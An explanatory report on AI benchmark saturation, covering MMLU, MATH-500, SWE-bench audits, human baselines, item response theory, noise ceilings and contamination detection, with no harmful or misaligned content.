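# Benchmark saturation and the design of dynamic, multidimensional AI evaluations

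## What is a benchmark, and when is it saturated?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed procedure for running systems on them and scoring the results. Each question or task is called an item. An answer key usually determines whether a response is correct. When an answer key isn't enough, a grader decides, which may be a person, a program that runs the submitted code, or another language model. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, and leaderboards rank systems by it.

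Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare products. Researchers follow the best score over the years to track progress. Scores also inform decisions about deployment and regulation. For regulation, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which governs when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. These uses all depend on discriminative power, which means that a real difference between two systems produces a score difference larger than the noise. A saturated benchmark has lost this power among the best systems, though people also use "saturated" for other conditions.

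### MMLU from 2020 to 2026

The best-known benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because language models were overtaking existing tests about as fast as researchers could write them. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Models are scored on 14,079 of the questions, and the rest serve as worked examples or are used to tune settings.

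For each question, the tester gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the question, followed by "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% in 2020, while three smaller versions did no better than chance. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

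Small changes to this procedure can make scores hard to compare. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) complained that model developers often produced their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways. They ran every model with the same simple prompts and published the scores on a leaderboard, along with all the prompts and answers.

MMLU is a static test set, meaning its items stay the same from one evaluation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and for some years it was. In August 2026, for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Agarwal and Jain looked up the published scores of four frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max). None of the four had a reported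 MMLU score. The highest MMLU score they could list was 90.6%, for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that trails frontier models by a wide margin on harder tests.

Several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, so developers may well have dropped it because it no longer distinguishes their models. Agarwal and Jain caution, however, that a missing score does not measure saturation, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make a model look better.

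### Three meanings of "saturated"

Some writers call a benchmark saturated once models reach the human score on it. Others use the term when scores are close to 100%. Akhtar and colleagues use it when the best models' scores are so similar that chance could account for the differences.

Chance matters because the items are only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. A model that can answer 90% of all questions of some kind will get slightly more or less than 90% on any particular 500 of them. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), for a score s on n items. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the gap is less than about twice its standard error, chance could easily have produced it.

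The first MMLU results show that a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they beat a human baseline. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. GPT-3 scored about nine points higher, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions, scored 48.9%. If beating the crowd workers counted as saturation, MMLU would have been saturated when it was released. Yet on a test this long, the five-point gap between the two models is about eight standard errors.

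How close scores are to 100% doesn't settle whether a benchmark is saturated either. On a 500-item test, the difference between 98% and 99% is not statistically significant, but on a test as long as MMLU, the same gap is about seven standard errors. And if the answer key contains mistakes, the highest score that a fully able system could honestly earn, known as the noise ceiling, is below 100%.

### Human baselines

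Still, the field has long used human performance as a standard. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year. SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, took them about another year. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

It is hard to decide which humans to test for a baseline, and how. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that crowd workers scored 34.5% and estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. No group of experts took the whole test. The researchers used the 95th percentile of real test-takers for exams where that figure was available (around 87% for the medical licensing questions) and made what they call "an educated guess" for the rest. A model that scored 60% would therefore have been far above the crowd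 workers and far below the expert estimate. Sarvam-105B's 90.6% is less than a point above the expert estimate, a difference that means little when part of the estimate is guesswork.

A human baseline depends on the testing conditions as well as on who is tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 participants 960 questions about pictures, drawn from ten benchmarks, and varied only how people saw them. Participants who glimpsed the picture for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%, and on one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat the people who had unlimited time.

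Published baselines seldom allow a reader to correct for this. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. For V\*, a test of spotting small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached 60.6% at best. Part of that gap may be because they saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. The comparison is also rough because the study used a sample of the items and a two-option format. Still, it is hard to tell from either number alone whether a model scoring 80% on V\* is better than people.

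Recent benchmark designers have made very different choices about whom to test:

- *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI.
- The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, tried each of its puzzle games on ten members of the public and took roughly the median finisher of each level as the standard.
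- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, used 24 specialists with research experience in the field of their task. They got paid time to read up beforehand, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

A system could easily pass the first of these standards and fail the last. Each is reasonable for its purpose, provided the report describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore asks developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they recruited them.

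### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. Their definition of saturation is the most useful one because it concerns what people need a benchmark for, and because it can be applied even when no humans have been tested.

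MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is a clear case of saturation. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues gathered for their study of 60 benchmarks, the five best scores, all from models released in 2025, run from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five problems. By the formula above, luck is a plausible explanation for any gap smaller than about 1.4 points. The highest- and lowest-scoring of these models answered the same 500 problems, which allows a sharper comparison than the formula makes. In the case most favorable to the leader, it solved every problem its rival solved and five more. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would still favor the same model one time in sixteen.

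LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, illustrates stagnation. Its top five models scored within 1.09 points of each other, a gap well within the noise for a test of about 1,000 items. But their scores were around 79%, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

The distinction affects what to do with a benchmark, because a stagnant one can become useful again when better models arrive, while a saturated one has no room left for them to improve the score. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the four frontier models it tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the results gave little indication of which was best. By August, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to Agarwal and Jain.

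As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, it can be hard to tell in practice whether a benchmark is saturated, because few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of the highest achievable score. If a fifth of LiveBench's items turned out to be faulty, 79% would be close to the highest score a model could legitimately reach, and the tie would be saturation after all.

Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models are being compared. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Agarwal and Jain list 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.2% for Inkling, a model from their mid-sized group, and 78.7% for Sarvam-105B. The test still separates a leading model from weaker ones, but we can't tell from these three scores whether it separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its closest rivals.

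### Mastery or lost resolution

Saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability and many models score near the maximum, they may have mastered the task, and researchers can move on to something harder. But the models may still differ in ways that matter, such as how they cope with unfamiliar problems, and the benchmark may be too easy, too small or too narrow to measure those differences.

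MATH-500 shows that current models can solve competition problems of its kind, though some of the problems may have leaked into training data. But a score of 98 or 99% is almost no help to someone choosing a model for research. Sarvam-105B has a reported score of 98.6%, within the narrow range of the five leaders, yet it scores 11.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. Claude Opus 5, which has no reported MATH-500 score, scores 64.7% on that exam.

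Researchers have tried several alternatives to the static test set. The most direct is to replace the items at intervals or generate new ones, so that they are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Another is to ask for long, open-ended answers and have a person or a language model grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. A test can also be a conversation in which a second language model plays the user and each turn depends on the previous ones. Finally, designers can put an agent (a model that works in steps and reacts to the results) into an interactive environment, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

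## How common is saturation, and what predicts it?

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the first large survey of benchmark histories. It covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, with data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. The results date from 2008 to mid-2021, before the current generation of language models.

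Only 51% of these benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. The researchers studied how scores develop on the 654 benchmarks that had at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. Some of these benchmarks use several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves, and a clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, rose steadily. Another 378 (35%) came close to their final level early on and then barely moved. The remaining 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

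Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten without saturation, because methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. Some flat stretches may also be gaps in the data, since the team estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record-setting results. The survey therefore shows that plateaus were common before 2022, but not how many were due to saturation.

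### Counting the benchmarks that models have passed

A simpler method is to pick a score and count the benchmarks on which a model has reached it. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models up to August 2025. At least one model had reached 80% accuracy on 27 of them. Of the other 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024.

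Deveci and Ataman's figures show that models had passed at most 27 of 37 benchmarks released before 2025, or 73%, because ten were still below 80%. Their conclusion that models had passed nearly all of them is overstated. The unpassed benchmarks were mostly new, which is unsurprising because developers tend to replace a benchmark with a harder one once their models do well on it.

Choosing a threshold is a bigger problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of weaknesses in AI evaluation, argues that no raw score can serve as a universal criterion for saturation. On LiveBench, for example, the top five models were practically tied at around 79%, so a rule that defines saturation as a score of 80% would count the benchmark as unsaturated.

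### A study of 60 benchmarks

The most thorough study so far, by Akhtar and colleagues, measures how well a benchmark separates the leading models. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added two more from a search of highly cited papers, and others by hand where they had too few of some kind, such as multilingual ones.

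That left 60 benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, including its release date, its number of items, who wrote them and the five best scores. A second person reviewed every entry. The sample represents popular text benchmarks, but its percentages are only a rough guide even for those, because some benchmarks were added by hand.

### The saturation index

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compute an index from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n. They start with a standard error for the gap between the two models:

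SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

They then divide the gap by this standard error, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 if the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation "very high" from 0.9 up, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below that.

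The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, the number of test items, but this one divides by √n, which treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had 32. The researchers chose √n so that the index would not depend too strongly on test length, but this choice can greatly change a benchmark's saturation rating. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 89%. With √n, the standard error is 7.4 points, R is 0.41 and S is about 0.85 ("high"). With n, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 2.29 and S is about 0.005 ("very low").

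The paper works through five benchmarks in detail. In the table below, the last two columns convert its figures to the usual standard error.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published S | Gap in usual standard errors | S with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 | 0.14 (low) |
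| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 | below 0.0001 (very low) |

Because of √n, a test's saturation can be rated "high" even when its top models differ by more than chance would normally produce between two equally good models. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart, yet the published saturation is "high". This can happen on any test with more than about 120 items.

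Using the full n would not fix the index, though. The first and fifth models are the highest and lowest scorers of five, so there will be a gap between their scores even if all five are equally good. If their errors were independent, the gap would typically be about 1.6 standard errors, and S with the full n would be around 0.07, or "low". In practice, models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the gap smaller. On MATH-500, for example, the gap is no larger than chance would produce, but the full-n index rates saturation as low. The √n version correctly treats such results as ties, but it also treats many real differences as ties.

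There is a case for a generous margin of error. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, differences in prompts, contamination and testing procedure can matter as much as the gap between two leading models. This noise doesn't shrink when a test gets longer, and the usual standard error doesn't include it. But researchers could measure it by running the same models under several set-ups, and there is no particular reason to expect √n to give the right allowance.

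### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks by the published index, and very high on 14 of those. Akhtar and colleagues tested how much these results depend on their choices. When they used the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The figure was 23.3% when they ignored test length, and 48.3% when they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth.

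They reply that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and that most benchmarks that moved went to a neighboring category. The first point is a good defense of comparisons between kinds of benchmark, which depend only on the order. It is a much weaker defense of the figure of 29, which depends on the categories. Using the full n can only lower S, so it could only reduce that count. Three of the five benchmarks in the table drop by two or three categories.

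The index also leaves out half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, the requirement that top scores be near the ceiling. Reliable ceilings are rare, so they use the best observed score, which always places the leading model at the ceiling. As a result, the index counts stagnation as well. LiveBench, a stagnant benchmark, has the highest value in the table, and a test so hard that every model scored close to zero would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at modest scores. Their result is best read as a finding that the top five scores were close together on about half of these benchmarks. Fewer were probably saturated in the strict sense.

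### What predicts saturation?

The researchers tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate for English-only tests, but they are older |
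| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced, mixed and synthetic | Partial support for expert-written tests |
| Closed-ended tests (such as multiple choice) saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed-ended, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | Weak trend with age, none with use once age is considered |
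| Tests built from templates saturate faster than free-form ones | 14 templated, 46 free-form | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

**Private test sets.** Keeping test questions secret should help if models score well because they saw the questions in training. In a slide presentation of the study, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "myth busting", saying they don't prevent saturation. The study included only four private benchmarks, which is too few to justify that claim. If we draw four benchmarks at random from a set of 60 in which 29 are saturated, all four will be unsaturated about one time in 15. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, comparing saturation rates would not have shown convincingly that secrecy helps. Comparing the index values uses more information, but still relies on four cases. The February 2026 preprint classed eight benchmarks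 as private, so it is also uncertain which benchmarks belong in each group. The study gives no reason to think that secrecy is enough on its own, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

The result for answer format is more reliable than the one for templates because the two groups it compares are nearly equal in size and similar in age. A large advantage for open-ended questions would probably have shown up. The template comparison includes only 14 templated benchmarks, and its p-value of 0.10 does not rule out a real difference.

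Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-written tests that still separated the leading models in their data. But MATH-500, which they also class as expert-written, is among the most saturated benchmarks in the study. Crowdsourced benchmarks had higher saturation rates, but they were also older on average. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low rates and were recent. Expert writing may well delay saturation, perhaps because experts can write harder questions, but the study can't separate this effect from that of the tests' age.

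**Languages.** The multilingual benchmarks were 32.9 months old on average and the English-only ones 48.9 months, so the researchers attribute most of the multilingual benchmarks' apparent advantage to their being newer. This explanation depends on how strongly age is linked to saturation.

**Age** is only weakly linked to saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average saturation index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. The researchers say this trend is not statistically significant. If each age group contained about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the 11.6-point difference would be around 16 points. The way benchmarks were selected may hide part of a real effect, because one that saturated quickly and fell out of use might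 never have appeared in five reports.

Popularity did not predict saturation any better. Benchmarks with more citations had a higher average saturation index, but the correlation between citations and saturation was not significant once the researchers controlled for age (0.22, p = 0.12). How often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports made practically no difference.

**Number of items.** Larger tests had lower saturation, and the researchers count test size among their strongest predictors. But the saturation index, S, is calculated partly from the number of items, so some of this link is automatic. For the two models in the earlier example, which score 92% and 89%, S is 0.95 on a test of 100 items, 0.85 on 1,000 and 0.59 on 10,000. The category drops from "very high" to "moderate" even though the models and their scores stay the same. Longer tests do make small differences easier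 to detect, but this follows from sampling statistics, whatever the survey found.

**Known flaws.** Akhtar and colleagues also compared 40 benchmarks that had documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, with 20 that had none. The flawed benchmarks were more saturated, but they were about 20 months older on average, and people have had more time to find mistakes in older tests.

The researchers then put these properties into a single regression model, in which age and test size again had the most consistent effects. The model accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, although the individual trends were weak. That figure measures how well the model fits the 60 benchmarks used to build it, so it is little guide to how well the model would predict saturation on new ones. Part of the association with test size is also built in, because test size helps determine the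 index. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimization against the same test pushes scores together over time, but acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause.

### Old leaderboards and follow-up studies

All of these results depend on public leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues warn that leaderboards for the same benchmark can use different set-ups, and that many leave out new models. Such gaps may be growing for older tests. Agarwal and Jain note that developers of recent frontier models have stopped reporting MMLU and MATH-500, so the top five models on a leaderboard can remain those of an earlier generation. The standard error also assumes that a score is an average over right and wrong answers, which is a poor fit for the translation tests in the sample, such as WMT. Akhtar and colleagues say that other kinds of metric need their own error estimates.

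Other researchers have begun to use the method. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark called CORE-Bench, applies the Akhtar team's test for whether the gap between first and fifth place exceeds the noise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reuses the team's index and data. Neither repeats the six hypothesis tests on a new sample of benchmarks, which would be needed to find out whether the age trend or the advantage of expert writing is real.

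### How fast it happens

Individual benchmarks show the speed of saturation more clearly than the age trend does. When the MATH dataset came out in March 2021, the best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 99.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset. When GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Two years later, the top five scores in Akhtar and colleagues' data ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%.

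In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI declared GPQA clearly saturated, about two and a half years after its release. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls that lifespan "remarkable staying power" and declares many other reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding clearly saturated too. The tasks in these benchmarks are in text, have answers that are easy to grade, and take a human expert no more than several hours.

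Benchmarks can also saturate abruptly. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), an audit that scores benchmarks on remaining headroom and other measures, warns that this can happen when a new training method or the use of tools spreads, or when a benchmark's data leak. The 241 curves that Ott and colleagues found to be flat for years before a sudden rise suggest that such jumps are not new. A benchmark on which every model does badly may therefore saturate sooner than its scores suggest.

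## Why does a fixed test stop separating strong models?

Scores at the top of a leaderboard can bunch together because the models are equally good. But a fixed test can also hide a real difference between models or show a false one. This can happen when the test has too few hard items left, some items are faulty, the answers have leaked, or developers have spent years tuning their models to it.

### Running out of hard items

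Educational testers use item response theory to work out how much an exam reveals about the people who sit it. The theory puts a test-taker's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b, on one scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Model ability and item difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance rises to 73% when the model's ability is one logit above the item's difficulty, and to 95% when it is three logits above.

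An item's information, p(1 − p), measures how precisely an answer to it estimates ability. It peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%, and drops to 0.0475 at 95% and about 0.01 at 99%. Because p(1 − p) is also the slope of the curve of success rate against ability, a real improvement in ability barely changes the score near the top.

Suppose one model is 0.25 logits better than another, and both take a test whose items are all equally difficult. The table shows how many items each model must answer before the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

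| Weaker model's score | Better model's score | Gap | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.2% | 6.2 points | about 500 |
| 95% | 96.1% | 1.1 points | about 2,900 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 points | about 14,000 |

The counts come from n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)². This formula is for an unpaired comparison, which uses only the two models' overall scores, p₁ and p₂, not which items each model solved.

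Even these counts are optimistic, because when the expected gap equals the threshold, the observed gap will fall below it by chance about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also includes power, the chance of detecting a real gap. Requiring 80% power roughly doubles the counts, to about 1,000 items at 50% and 6,000 at 95%. By comparison, MATH-500 has 500 items and GPQA Diamond has 198.

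A test is effectively even shorter when its questions are related. MGSM, a multilingual math test, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. When Miller accounted for this overlap, the standard error nearly doubled.

### Comparing models item by item

Real tests mix easy and hard items, so an unpaired comparison needs even more items. If both models always solve nine-tenths of the items and the weaker one solves half of the rest, the weaker model still scores 95%, but the same 0.25-logit advantage applies only to the hard tenth. The overall gap shrinks to 0.6 points, and the unpaired comparison needs about 8,900 items.

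A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each item. Where both succeed, the difference is zero and adds no noise. On this mixed test, pairing cuts the number of items needed to about 5,000, of which 500 are hard. The test where the models scored around 50% also needed 500 items, so the 4,500 easy items here only make the test more expensive to run. Pairing helps to the extent that the same items are hard for both models. It would not have helped in the table above, where all items were equally difficult.

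Another source of noise is the model itself, which may solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to count as different in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing alone lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons, so running a test several times can be an easy way to make its comparisons more precise.

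Neither method helps much when the leading systems succeed and fail on the same items. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, is an extreme example. It consists of 500 bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the description and the code from before the fix, and writes a code change, or patch. The patch succeeds if it passes a set of tests that the agent can't see.

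*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzes the task-by-task results of 134 systems submitted to the test's public leaderboard between 2023 and 2025. It fits an item response model that estimates how sharply success on each task rises with ability. Under this model, the test provided more than twice as much information about a middling system as about one in the top ten (278 versus 118). The top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks could separate them.

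The two leading systems each solved 396 tasks and disagreed on only 36. A paired test would separate them only if one had solved at least 25 of those 36, a lead of 14 tasks. An unpaired comparison would require a lead of about 25, but the leaders were tied. Among the top thirty systems, Liu and colleagues found no neighboring pair that a paired test could separate. Some systems further apart on the leaderboard did differ significantly. These made up 194 of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, although only 41 pairs still differed after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

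Removing the uninformative tasks doesn't help separate strong models. When the researchers rescored the top thirty systems on only the 209 tasks where the top twenty had differing results, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no neighbors that could be separated, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which both systems agree. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help only slowly, since it would take about 26,000 of them to separate a typical pair of neighbors near the top. A better remedy is to add tasks on which systems disagree, with most of the disagreements favoring the same system.

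The data include only one run per system, so repeated runs might have separated some pairs. SWE-bench Verified is also an extreme case. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of systems, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs were separable. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reanalyzed another public leaderboard and found that about a third of the gaps between neighbors were not significant after correction.

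### Faulty items and the noise ceiling

The calculations so far assume that a correct answer always counts as correct. But if a share f of the items is faulty, and a fully able system still gets credit on a fraction g of those, the noise ceiling is

C = 1 − f(1 − g)

An audit of the items gives an estimate of f. This estimate is a better guide to the ceiling than the best score so far, which Akhtar and colleagues had to use.

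MMLU was an early case. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. Some were unclear, some had no right answer or several, and some had the wrong answer in the key. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. Many chemistry errors came from copying. In one example, part of a multi-line question became option A.

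If a system gets no credit on faulty items (g = 0), the ceiling for MMLU is 93.5%. The ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because guessing among four options would earn credit on a quarter of those items, which raises it to about 95%. The exact figure depends on the type of fault. A strong system always loses the point when the answer key is wrong, but it has an even chance of getting the point when two options are correct.

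Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors distorted rankings. On virology, one Llama 3.1 model went from 16th place to first when they counted only the error-free questions. This is weak evidence because only 43 such questions remained, and all ten models compared got between 37 and 40 of them right. The original ranks also came from a longer list of models. The estimate of how many questions are faulty is much better supported than the claim about ranks.

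### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks have a subtler problem, because they usually grade solutions with tests that a project's developers wrote for one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

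The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three.

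Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If an honest solver fails all of them, the noise ceiling is 83.6%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests rarely reject correct patches. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, about 14 tasks below the ceiling, but an unpaired comparison at that level can only detect gaps of about 25 tasks or more. Scores had risen only six points in six months, and a reader who assumed the ceiling was 100% could easily have concluded that progress in AI programming was slowing.

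Evaluators can also use a noise ceiling to spot leakage, meaning any way the answer reaches a system before or during the test.

A system can't score above the ceiling through ability alone. If a task's tests require a name that the task description doesn't give, a system can pass only by guessing the name or already knowing it. A score well above the ceiling therefore suggests that the system has seen the answers, unless the auditors counted too many tasks as unsolvable.

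Leakage can also contribute to a score below the ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test. The top ten systems in Liu and colleagues' analysis of leaderboard data also solved faulty tasks. They collectively solved 449 different tasks, but only 418 are outside the group that OpenAI found faulty, so at least 31 of the tasks they solved were faulty.

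### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the new test had worse flaws than the old one. Its author had checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests that barely checked the feature in question. One task required a wrong answer, because its tests expected an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of".

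Five months later OpenAI agreed that the test was unsound. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. The human review, with five engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

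Some of the faults make tasks easier, so subtracting 30% from 100% does not give the ceiling. A test with low coverage, for example, lets incomplete solutions pass, and an able system passes it too. The table leaves these tasks out of the count.

| | Agent review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks whose main fault is a lenient test | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken tasks | 23.3% | 24.7% |
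| Implied noise ceiling | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews disagree about the number of broken tasks but imply nearly the same ceiling. The best score was about four or five points above that ceiling, a gap of roughly 26 to 37 tasks. Leakage could explain the gap, or some of the tasks may have been unfair but still solvable, because a good programmer could guess from the surrounding code what the tests required. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so outsiders can't rescore old results to check these explanations.

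Faults are common in other benchmarks too, though their number varies widely. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 137 of 500 items checked from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of the 198 items in GPQA Diamond. If a strong model loses the point on every faulty item, the highest score it can reach is about 73% on Humanity's Last Exam and 97% on GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 5's 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam would then be about 8 points below the highest possible score rather than 35. An automated audit can flag sound items by mistake, so 73% is a rough estimate, but the exam may have less room left than its scores suggest.

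### Detecting contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data, is hard to rule out for any public test. The most direct way to detect it is to get a model to recite the answer. For its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, its official fix, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated the replies, and another check made sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

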